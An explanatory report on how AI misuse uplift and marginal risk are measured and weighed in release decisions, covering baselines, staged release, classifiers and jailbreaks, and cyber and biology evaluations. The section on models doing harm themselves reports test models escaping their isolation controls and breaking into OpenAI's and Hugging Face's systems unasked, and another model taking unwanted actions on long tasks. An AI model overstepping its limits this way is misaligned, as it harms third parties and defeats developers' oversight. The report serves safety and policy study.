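# Do misuse risks justify delaying the release of a language model? How help to non-experts is measured and weighed

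## What uplift means and how a model reaches the public

A large language model is a computer program trained on an enormous amount of text to answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out long tasks by itself. Many of its skills can be used for harm as easily as for good. A model that can find a flaw in a hospital's network software helps both the engineers who want to repair the flaw and a criminal who wants to use it to break in. A developer that has just finished such a model must decide whether to release it to everyone, release it only to people it trusts, or wait, which keeps it from both the engineers and the criminal.

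The case for delaying a model's release depends largely on how much the model would add to what people can already do. Criminals had search engines, manuals and each other long before language models, and many now have older models too. Delay protects almost nobody if the new model only repeats what they could find in an afternoon, but the case for it is much stronger if the model lets someone do something they could never have done otherwise.

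The usual word for this difference is uplift, which means how much better a person performs a task with a model than the same kind of person does without it. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used a narrower definition when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It counted only information or advice that helps malicious people cause serious harm and that they could not have got elsewhere, for instance from a search engine. A model that saves its user three weeks by gathering scattered public facts into a clear answer provides uplift under the first definition but not under Anthropic's, because he could have found the facts himself.

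### Novices, technical users and specialists

Suppose three people try to break into an online shop whose server runs old software with a publicly known flaw. A novice, meaning someone with no training in the field, downloads and runs someone else's attack script. If the script crashes because the shop has configured its server a little differently, he can't get any further. A technical user, such as an office programmer who has never attacked a system, can read the script, see roughly why it crashed and perhaps fix it over a weekend. A specialist, meaning someone trained in the task itself, can write her own script in a morning.

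If all three use the same model, the novice may go from failing to succeeding, while the programmer saves a weekend and the specialist saves a morning. The specialist's savings add up if she attacks shops for a living. So it makes little sense to ask how much uplift a model gives without saying to whom.

Novice hackers, known as script kiddies, used to need code from better programmers even to exploit known flaws, as Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study from the research institute RAND. An agent, which is a model that runs tools and carries out many steps with little human direction, can now write and run that code on demand. This makes the idea of uplift somewhat less clear, because when the agent does nearly all the work, a person's performance with the model comes close to what the model can do alone.

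The labels also depend on the task. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, counted people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments as novices. Of their 57 participants, 47 had a scientific or technical background and could program in Python. Most of those 47 would probably be classed as technical users in a hacking study. A finding about "novices" may therefore describe people who are much more capable than the word suggests.

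### Compared with what?

Uplift is the difference a model makes compared with a baseline, which is whatever the comparison group may use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries, give internet access alone as the typical example. Zhang and colleagues applied this baseline strictly by letting their comparison group search the web but not use even Google's AI search summaries. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, likewise gave AI tools to half of their 157 participants and none to the rest.

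Real attackers don't have to follow that rule. A new model might add a great deal to what a novice can do with a search engine but very little to what the same novice can do with last year's models. A developer deciding whether to release one more model mostly needs the comparison with last year's models, because it comes closer to measuring marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools make possible.

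*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that some researchers use "baseline" for a separate group without AI, and others for a test of the same people before they get AI. The before-and-after comparison is weaker because people also improve with practice. A randomised controlled trial avoids this problem by assigning people by chance to a group with the model or a group without it, so that (on average, and with enough people) the groups differ only in whether they have the model. Researchers also use "expert baseline" to mean the score of specialists on the same task. This score shows how novices with the model compare with specialists, but measuring how much the model helped them requires a comparison with novices who don't have it.

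Even with a good comparison group there are several ways to state the result. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a ratio, which divides performance with AI by performance without it:

U = (performance with AI) / (performance without AI)

A ratio of 1 means no uplift, and a ratio of 5 means a fivefold improvement. If 2 in 100 novices can break into a practice network unaided and 10 in 100 can with a model, the ratio is 5. If the model raises the success rate of technical users from 40 in 100 to 48 in 100, their ratio is only 1.2, although the model has added 8 successful intruders per 100 people in both groups. Uplift therefore looks much larger for novices when measured as a ratio, but the same for both groups when measured in percentage points.

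The ratio fails in the case that matters most, when no novice succeeds unaided, because the calculation divides by zero and uplift becomes infinite. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* accepts this as a way to represent a person who becomes newly capable of a harmful task. But a developer would surely want to know whether one novice in a hundred succeeds with the model's help or ninety do, and the ratio is infinite in both cases.

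People also use "uplift" to mean different things. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, researchers at RAND have used it for any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute has tied it to use by bad actors, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has used it for the improvement from one model version to the next. The term remains in use, but the paper argues for dropping it because "uplift" implies improvement, and a model can also leave people no better off or mislead them. A usable claim about uplift specifies who had which model, what they tried to do, how long they had and what the comparison group could use.

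### Ways to release a model, and which ones a developer can undo

Developers tend to widen access in steps. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a path from research in closed-off test environments to internal deployment and then external deployment. Internal use is the easiest step to reverse, since the company only has to revoke its employees' access.

Selected partners get access next. Anthropic, for example, sells one model under two names. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against use for hacking, and Claude Mythos 5, without those safeguards, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. It kept this arrangement for the November versions, and organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*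 (2026). "Releasing the model" can therefore mean releasing most of its abilities to everyone and the riskiest ones to a few organisations.

In a public service, anyone may use the model, but it stays on computers that the developer controls or rents. People send it requests through an app or through an API, a connection that lets their own software send requests. The researcher Shevlane named this kind of arrangement structured access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes its purpose as letting the developer enforce rules, monitor how people use the model and take access away. Anthropic showed that taking access away works in practice when it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for a time after their launch and then restored them.

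Shutting a model down stops further help, but it can't take back attack code that a user has already saved. It also protects little if the model has already leaked. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) as of December 2025, but they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers. Anthropic has also reported large-scale attempts to train rival models on Claude's answers, a method that copies some of a model's ability without stealing its weights.

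Some developers publish a model's weights. Anyone can then download this open-weight model, run it privately and alter it. Bengio and colleagues say that nobody can reverse the release. A website that hosts the files can delete them, which will stop some casual users, but copies survive elsewhere. The developer can't watch what people do with those copies or make anyone install a corrected version. Users can also remove the refusals that the developer trained into the model. But open weights also let researchers study the model closely, let people keep sensitive data on their own machines, and let groups that could never afford to train a model adapt one, for example to a minority language.

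Publishing a model's weights does not mean that everyone can run it right away. When the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, the public could use the hosted version at once and download the weights eleven days later. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that Moonshot recommended at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run large models, which is far beyond the means of a novice working alone. A well-funded group might be able to run the model, and so might a company that then rents out access to it. The paper therefore suggests recording separate dates for the announcement, the hosted service, the release of the weights and the point at which a given kind of user can run the model.

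A cautious developer therefore has a reason to release a model in stages. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends this approach, in which access grows gradually while the developer looks for unexpected uses and adjusts its safeguards. A developer can start with a hosted service and publish the weights later if little goes wrong, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) stresses that it cannot undo the release of the weights.

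### Safeguards, classifiers and jailbreaks

Safeguards are measures to stop harmful use of a model that people can access. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, checks who its customers are and monitors what they ask. Many developers add classifiers, separate programs that read requests or answers and block those they judge harmful. When a classifier on Claude Fable 5 detects a request about hacking, for example, an older and weaker model answers instead. Anthropic tuned these classifiers to be cautious and admitted they would sometimes flag innocent requests. At launch, they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A jailbreak gets a model to do what its safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of requests. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them so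 slow and costly that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. The relevant measure for a release is therefore residual uplift, the help a determined person can still get with the safeguards in place.

### When the model itself does the harm

Apart from helping people with bad intentions, a model can also do damage that nobody asked for, and developers have held models back for this reason too.

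The clearest case is in OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which describes internal tests of hacking ability in which the company's models ran with reduced safeguards so that testers could see their full capabilities. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data and that nobody had told them to target.

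On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave this incident as one of two reasons for the company's slowdown, which included a two-week pause in one kind of training. The other reason was early evidence that an unfinished model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" capability threshold for hacking. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt. News coverage did not keep the two reasons separate. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the slowdown possibly the first public example of a leading lab slowing a model specifically over "cyber concerns", which could refer equally to a criminal using a model or a model acting on its own.

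A month earlier, OpenAI had paused its own staff's access to another model. OpenAI explains in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that the model had taken unwanted actions during long tasks, and that tests before deployment had missed this behavior. No outside users were involved, and OpenAI would have learned nothing about the problem by measuring uplift.

Misuse and malfunctions also need different remedies. Checking customers' identities can help against a customer who wants to rob a bank, but a model that escapes a test environment calls for a stronger environment. Keeping a model from the public prevents misuse by the public, but the developer's own staff may still run it. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat malicious use and malfunctions as separate kinds of risk, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the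 misuse of open-weight models separately from loss of control. Uplift is a misuse risk, but the same hacking skill can contribute to both kinds of risk, so one test result may worry a developer about both.

### Why the debate is mostly about hacking and biology

People also misuse language models for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, among other things documented by Bengio and colleagues. But Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 watch for hacking, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model. Apart from copying, these topics are a fair guide to what developers fear most from their strongest models.

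Many people carry out hacking attacks, and many of them do it for money. Bengio and colleagues report that underground markets already sell ready-made AI attack tools. They also cite an industry count in which ransomware attacks on industrial organisations rose 87% in a year, though they suspect that AI played only a secondary part in such increases. Most attacks are survivable because victims can restore their files and vendors can repair the flaw. Defenders can also use the same models to find flaws first, a benefit that Sperisen and colleagues note is not measured by tests of attack alone. But with so many attackers, a small uplift for each could add up to a lot of harm.

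Very few people try to make biological weapons, and those who do need equipment, controlled materials and practical skill. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) emphasises how much harder it is to produce a dangerous agent in a laboratory than to describe one with a model's help, especially for someone without training. But a contagious disease spreads beyond the place where an attacker releases it, and the worst outcomes would be catastrophic. A model could therefore contribute to a catastrophe by helping even one group that would otherwise have failed.

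This difference also affects the evidence. Researchers can build a practice network, let people attack it and count the break-ins, and companies can study real attacks afterwards. Laws, international treaties and the danger of publishing the results rule out an equivalent experiment with a biological weapon, so researchers mostly measure help with harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. Biological attacks are also attempted so rarely that a year without one proves little. In 2025 several developers had no proof that their new models could help a novice make a biological weapon, but they added safeguards because their tests could not rule it out.

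## Counting only the added risk, for novices and for specialists

A developer that can't rule out misuse still has to decide how much the possibility should count. Developers increasingly start from marginal risk, and Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned that idea into a procedure with six steps. They wrote it for open-weight models, but the steps work for any release. One of their own examples was a model that searches software for security flaws:

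1. Name the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. People who hunt for flaws in order to exploit them range from lone hackers to governments.
2. Describe the risk that exists without the model. Attackers have long used fuzzers, which are programs that feed software strange input until something breaks.
3. Describe the existing defences. Defenders can run the same fuzzers first, companies pay outsiders to report flaws, and a well-built network has several layers, so that one flaw doesn't open everything.
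4. Look for evidence that the model adds risk. In February 2024 the authors knew of no malicious user who had successfully automated the search with an open-weight model.
5. Judge how easily defenders could respond. Researchers had already used language models to make a popular fuzzer cover more code.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools than attackers, and that stronger models would not upset the balance between them.

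The authors concluded that the marginal risk from this use was low, but they came to the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop could already produce such images, but once somebody had adapted an open-weight image model to a particular victim, people with no editing skill could use it on an ordinary laptop, and little could stop them.

The low rating for hacking dates from early 2024, but the sixth step lets a reader in 2026 see which assumptions to recheck. Those assumptions look much weaker in a year when OpenAI slowed its work partly because of a model's hacking ability.

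Kapoor and colleagues also used the six steps to grade seven earlier studies of misuse, published between 2019 and 2023. Six were incomplete, and four, including the ones on hacking and biology, gave no evidence of marginal risk. They noted that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it can't show by itself that open-weight models have made society less safe. Researchers have since run controlled trials of the kind that was missing. But according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, from November 2026, most evaluations still don't measure models systematically against existing tools and proprietary models.

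The six steps aren't a rule for releasing models, because they leave out the benefits of a release and the downsides of withholding it, and they can't cover dangers nobody has thought of yet.

### What the US draft guidance recommends

The US standards agency, NIST, built its advice to developers on the same comparison. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the second public draft of its voluntary guidelines known as AI 800-1, covers only marginal risk. More than 70 experts commented on the first draft, and NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) lists a clearer emphasis on marginal risk among the changes.

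NIST asks developers to write threat profiles, each pairing a type of attacker with a harmful task, and to estimate how likely and how serious the harm would be. The estimate should account for the tools attackers already have, including existing models. It should also reflect how many attackers there are, what they want, and which physical obstacles remain, such as the need for controlled materials. If a developer can't adequately manage the risk left after adding safeguards, NIST advises it to consider changing or delaying the release.

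Testing all this properly is expensive, so NIST allows a shortcut. Suppose laboratory tests have shown researchers how much model A helps. If model B scores much lower than A on written questions about laboratory work, B's developer might conclude, without running its own laboratory study, that B's risk is manageable. This is reasonable for a small company with a weaker model, but it depends on the written scores tracking laboratory performance, and any mistake about model A carries over to the assessment of model B.

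### Adding up harm across skill groups

A new model may help novices, technical users and specialists all at once. The harm it adds is then a sum over the groups:

added harm = sum over groups of (number of would-be attackers × rise in success rate × harm per success)

All the numbers in the following example are invented. One unit of harm is the damage done by one successful novice.

| Group | Would-be attackers | Success rate without the model | Success rate with it | Added successes | Harm per success | Added harm |
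|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Technical users | 1,000 | 2% | 3% | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Specialists | 50 | 40% | 50% | 5 | 100 | 500 |

Novices account for 40 of the 55 added successes, but specialists account for 500 of the 590 units of added harm. Police, who count incidents, would therefore worry more about novices, while insurers, who count losses, would worry more about specialists. The number of successful attacks more than doubles, from 50 to 105, but total harm rises by only 28%, from 2,110 units to 2,700, because specialists were already doing most of the damage.

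Ratios would mislead here too. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

The ranking changes easily. Specialists rank first because each of their successes does a hundred times as much damage as a novice's. If it did only eight times as much, specialists and novices would each add 40 units, and technical users would add the most, at 50. If the harms stayed the same but there were 125,000 novices instead of 10,000, the novices would add 500 units, as many as the specialists. So would 10,000 novices if the model raised their success rate to 5.1% instead of 0.5%. If specialists already know everything the model can tell them, they add nothing.

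The assumption I'd call shakiest in most such sums is the low figure for harm per novice.

Assigning less harm to each novice success makes sense for hackers, since a novice picks weak targets and uses crude tools. But a contagious disease spreads equally well whoever releases it, so for that threat each novice success should also count as 100 units of harm. The novices' 40 added successes would then do 4,000 units of harm, eight times as much as the specialists' added successes.

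The formula also holds the number of attackers and attempts constant, and a model can change both. For hacking, NIST distinguishes between automation, which lets an attacker make more attempts, attainment, which raises his success rate, and accessibility, which brings in new attackers. In NIST's example, a model automates work that takes up 20% of an attacker's time, so he can carry out 25% more attacks if he spends all the time he saves on them. In the invented example, 25% more attacks would give the specialists five more successes even if the model made them no better at any single attack. If the model also attracted another 10,000 novices, who succeeded 0.5% of the time, they would add 50 successes, more than the 40 gained by helping the novices who were already trying. NIST warns that real effects won't scale in such simple proportion, because each extra target may be harder to break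 into than the last, or easier attacks may tempt more people to try.

Real numbers for the table are hard to find. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates each quantity for a world without language models, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert review, and then estimates how much the models change it. This is easier for hacking than for biological weapons, because there have been so few biological attacks.

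### Whose uplift matters more

Developers' safety policies and studies concentrate on people without expertise. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an Amazon model helped people plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Participants in the biology part had passed at least one relevant college-level course but had not finished a degree in the field. The researchers deliberately excluded people with no skill and people with a lot of it. They confirmed material uplift over public tools only for radiological attacks. The study does not show how much the model would help somebody with a doctorate.

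The argument for concentrating on novices is that they far outnumber specialists. If one adult in a million wanted to kill thousands of people (another invented figure), a country with 100 million adults would have about 100 such people, but on average only 0.1 of them would be among its 100,000 trained biologists. Lack of skill may be all that has stopped some of the others. NIST likewise suggests that developers pay particular attention to whether a model lowers the barriers for less sophisticated attackers.

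Those who worry more about specialists reply that specialists benefit first. A specialist knows what to ask, notices when an answer is wrong and may already have access to a laboratory, so she can get useful help from a model that would only confuse a novice. By the time novices start succeeding in trials, specialists may have had that help for several generations of models. On this view, there is little reassurance in a large 2025 laboratory trial that found no significant rise in the share of novices who completed a series of virus-related tasks.

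History seems to support the specialists' side. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate training in science. The FBI concluded that a senior researcher at a US Army biodefence laboratory had posted the anthrax letters of 2001. Malice evidently isn't spread as evenly as the one-in-a-million calculation assumes, and a group can recruit the skills it needs. But the historical record mostly contains people who got far enough to be noticed. Untrained people who gave up early would be missing from it, and a model might help them most.

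A model can also give a true expert only limited help. NIST notes that some attackers are already likely to succeed, so a model makes less difference to them. The greater concern may be people who have most of the necessary training but are stuck on one technique, such as a biology graduate who has never worked with viruses.

Much of the disagreement is about timing. Uplift should appear first among specialists, so a developer that tests only novices risks getting its warning late. Novices could still add more harm than specialists once models can guide them through a whole attack, particularly if the harm doesn't depend on the attacker's skill.

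Specialists are harder to test than novices because their experience varies widely, from recent graduates to professors with twenty years in the laboratory, and few have weeks to spare. One solution is to give each specialist two similar tasks, one with the model and one without, and to reverse the order for half of them so that practice doesn't distort the result. Averages can mislead with novices too, so NIST advises researchers to look closely at the best performers, a few of whom may be dangerous even when the average gain is small.

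### When the same help is available elsewhere

Holding back a new model seems pointless if attackers can already get the same help from a rival's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a statement in one developer's policy that the marginal risk of releasing its own model is probably low if other models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. The dispute over the US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline centered on the same argument.

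The argument is sound for a single release and a fixed baseline. If novices succeed 5% of the time with a public model, a second model that gives them the same success rate adds no risk, provided they would otherwise have used the first.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that the policies of at least six developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to rivals' models. If one of them weakens its safeguards, the total risk of misuse stays the same only if attackers know about a rival's riskier model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the last unlikely. A criminal who uses a famous chatbot may never have heard of a more dangerous open-weight model, or may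 not have the hardware to run it.

The developer also has to know what the rival's model can do and how well its safeguards work. Companies struggle to establish this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it hadn't determined whether the model had definitely passed the threshold for stronger safeguards.

OpenAI's April 2025 policy set conditions for using the argument. The company would have to confirm rigorously that a rival had released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, acknowledge publicly that it was lowering its own safeguards, and keep them stronger than the rival's. These conditions prevent OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but they still allow it to lower its standards in response to a less careful rival.

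Some critics reject counting only marginal risk. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, compares an AI developer to a virus laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Most people would want to shut that laboratory down no matter how many others were equally careless. Counting only marginal risk can indeed make reckless companies look safer than they are. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 99.2% with all three and 96% with any two, so each developer can truthfully claim to add only 3.2 percentage points.

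Courts have faced this problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have made him ill. Each mine's owner could argue that he would have fallen ill anyway, yet some courts would hold every owner liable. That is a good reason not to excuse a developer merely because others are just as bad, but it doesn't show that one developer's restraint would have prevented the harm, which is what a decision about delay mostly depends on.

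### When the baseline moves

Suppose novices succeed at some attack 2% of the time with a search engine. Five models then come out in turn, each raising the success rate by 3 percentage points. After the fifth, novices succeed 17% of the time. Each developer can accurately report an increase of 3 points, but together the five releases have added 15. If the developers' policies call for delay only when a model adds 5 points or more, they won't delay any of the five.

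*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper by Chen and Alaga, attributes this problem to the choice between two baselines. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by allowing only 2023 technology, while a post-AI baseline includes the riskiest models already available. Chen and Alaga found that developers did not consistently specify which one they used. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likewise warns that total risk can gradually rise undetected when the baseline keeps shifting.

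NIST's draft is open to the same problem because it counts existing models among the tools attackers already have. The sliding scale in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* is open to it too. The framework recommends the most intensive testing for open-weight models that surpass the best closed ones, and only light measures for those well below them. As the best closed models improve, an open-weight model that would have needed intensive testing one year could qualify for light measures a year or two later, even though its abilities are the same.

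*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies measure added risk against a baseline that also includes the models they expect competitors to release, each may behave recklessly partly because it assumes the others will.

Withholding the fifth model doesn't undo the effects of the first four. Its developer can prevent at most 3 points of the 15-point increase, so the latest available models are the right comparison for estimating the direct effect of one delay. But that estimate leaves out the effect on later release decisions, because the fifth model, once released, becomes part of the baseline for the sixth. A government or industry body that wants to limit the total increase also needs a fixed baseline and a plan for what to do when the total gets too high.

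The reply is also weaker for hosted models, because their developers can still withdraw them or strengthen their safeguards. If the first four models are all hosted, the 12 points they added are at least partly reversible. Risk added by open-weight models is not reversible, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging each open-weight release only against the previous one a "slippery slope".

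A fixed baseline has its own weakness because defences change too. If companies have used the same five models to repair their software, a novice who could break into 17% of the networks of 2023 may get into a much smaller share of today's. Anyone who keeps 2023 as the reference year for attackers' tools therefore has to measure success against current defences.

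## Tests of the model without a human user

Developers usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, which is too short for a trial with people. A researcher who helped run a large laboratory trial with novices, together with the organisation Active Site, describes the problem in a post for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A team of four worked on the trial for over a year, participants spent eight weeks on their tasks, and four new frontier models came out in the meantime. Money was less of an obstacle, since the trial cost $1.9 million and he estimates that two well-known sets of biology questions cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million. But a developer can reuse the questions on every new model without recruiting anyone.

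Developers begin by testing the model alone. They compare its answers with those of specialists, set it hacking challenges and ask experts to probe it for dangerous knowledge. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on the most dangerous capabilities of its models, calls for automated tests of every model it covers. If the results leave doubt, the company can order "deep dives", such as expert probing or laboratory studies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, also chose early on to focus on automated tests, partly because it often gets access to a model only shortly before release, according to the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*.

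A model that refuses to answer a question about viruses scores zero on it, even if it could have answered correctly. OpenAI therefore tests a version that rarely refuses, at its highest settings and with the best software tools available. If the company plans to publish the weights, its policy suggests also retraining the model, because an attacker could do the same.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

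The best-known question set of this kind is the Virology Capabilities Test, which researchers mainly from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published in 2025. According to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #52*, it has 322 questions that combine text and images and are about solving problems in virology lab work. Virologists with doctorates wrote and checked the questions, looking for ones that a web search wouldn't answer, including some that depend on knowledge people normally pick up by working in a lab.

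Human virologists averaged 22.1% on the test, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. All but one of the leading models tested beat the human average. o3 also outscored 94% of individual virologists on questions from their own specialties. The researchers recommended keeping the most dangerous of these skills out of public models and giving vetted scientists access instead. xAI, the maker of the Grok models, added safeguards as a result.

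The result is impressive, but o3 still got more than half the questions wrong. A virologist might notice a bad answer that a novice would use in an experiment. The virologists' scores, like any expert baseline, also don't show how much the model would help anyone.

In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025, ten times each, on eight sets of biology questions. The best score on the text-only virology questions more than quadrupled over that period. The leading models of 2026 remain well ahead of the virologists, and according to the METR post, models now beat experts on most biology question sets. Developers can therefore no longer point to below-specialist scores to argue that models know too little to be dangerous.

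### Hacking challenges and practice networks

The simplest test of hacking ability is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must break into a small system and find a hidden piece of text. AISI has used such challenges for years, and in April 2026 it tried them on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations because of how well it can hack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level challenges. No model could complete any of these before April 2025.

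Each challenge tests a narrow skill, whereas a real attack may need dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built a practice network called "The Last Ones", which takes 32 steps to take over, and estimated that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial site. But it got stuck on the site's ordinary office computers, so the failure is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

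AISI had made both networks easier to attack than most real ones. It gave the model a way in, had nobody defending the networks, and didn't penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access. It couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

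A few weeks later AISI tested a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The first completion of Cooling Tower clearly matters, but the rise on The Last Ones is less informative than it looks, because 3 successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

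AISI also estimates the longest task that a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Its estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but AISI could no longer tell by how much. Its collection included only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process.

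### How large a jump Mythos Preview was

The research group Epoch AI tried to settle whether Anthropic had exaggerated. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), its review of the public evidence from June, separates two skills an attacker needs, which are finding a flaw in software and then writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw).

Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of them about writing exploits, into one index. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. The two models scored about the same on some tests, which some sceptics had cited. In several of these tests, the testers used an early internal version of Mythos Preview. In others, both models scored close to the maximum, which hid the difference between them.

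The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, as companies began using Mythos Preview to check their software. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. The maintainers of curl, one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools.

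Epoch AI concluded that the jump in exploit writing was real, and that the model's advantage in finding flaws probably came from fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws mattered. Exploit writing may be the more worrying skill to give novices. Someone who wants to break into a shop running outdated software doesn't need to find a flaw, because it is already public.

Comparing a model with the trend also comes closer to measuring its marginal risk than comparing it with human experts does. If the trend had continued, other models would have reached the same level about seven months later anyway.

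### From scores to thresholds

Developers use capability thresholds to turn such results into decisions. OpenAI's policy sets two levels, High and Critical, for each danger it tracks. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. The notes *CB Threat Models* give the wording of CB-1, and ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* describes the May 2026 revision of CB-2.

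| Threshold | What a model that reaches it can do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, for hacking | Remove limits on the scale of attacks, either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice |
| OpenAI, Critical, for hacking | Find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal |
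| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new chemical or biological weapon |

OpenAI requires strong safeguards before release at the High level, and during development as well at the Critical level. Under its policy, the company must halt development at Critical until it has worked out what those safeguards should be. OpenAI was still applying these definitions in September 2026, although Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, had reported in August that a new version was coming.

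GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists the safeguards that Anthropic promises at its chemical and biological thresholds whatever its competitors do, including classifiers, access controls and protection of the weights. Anthropic also recommends that all developers provide a "strong argument" that catastrophe won't become significantly more likely, but it doesn't commit to meeting that standard alone. Google DeepMind's threshold covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to a comparison of company policies by Gupta and colleagues, the threshold refers to attackers with moderate resources and measures a model's help against a baseline.

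OpenAI's hacking thresholds describe what a model can do by itself, so testing the model alone is a fairly direct way to check them. CB-1 and OpenAI's High threshold for biology describe help given to a person. The High threshold is met when a model gives people with basic training more help than the tools of 2021 could, and the fixed date prevents new models from gradually raising the baseline. A question set can't measure the help described in either threshold, because no one receives help during the test.

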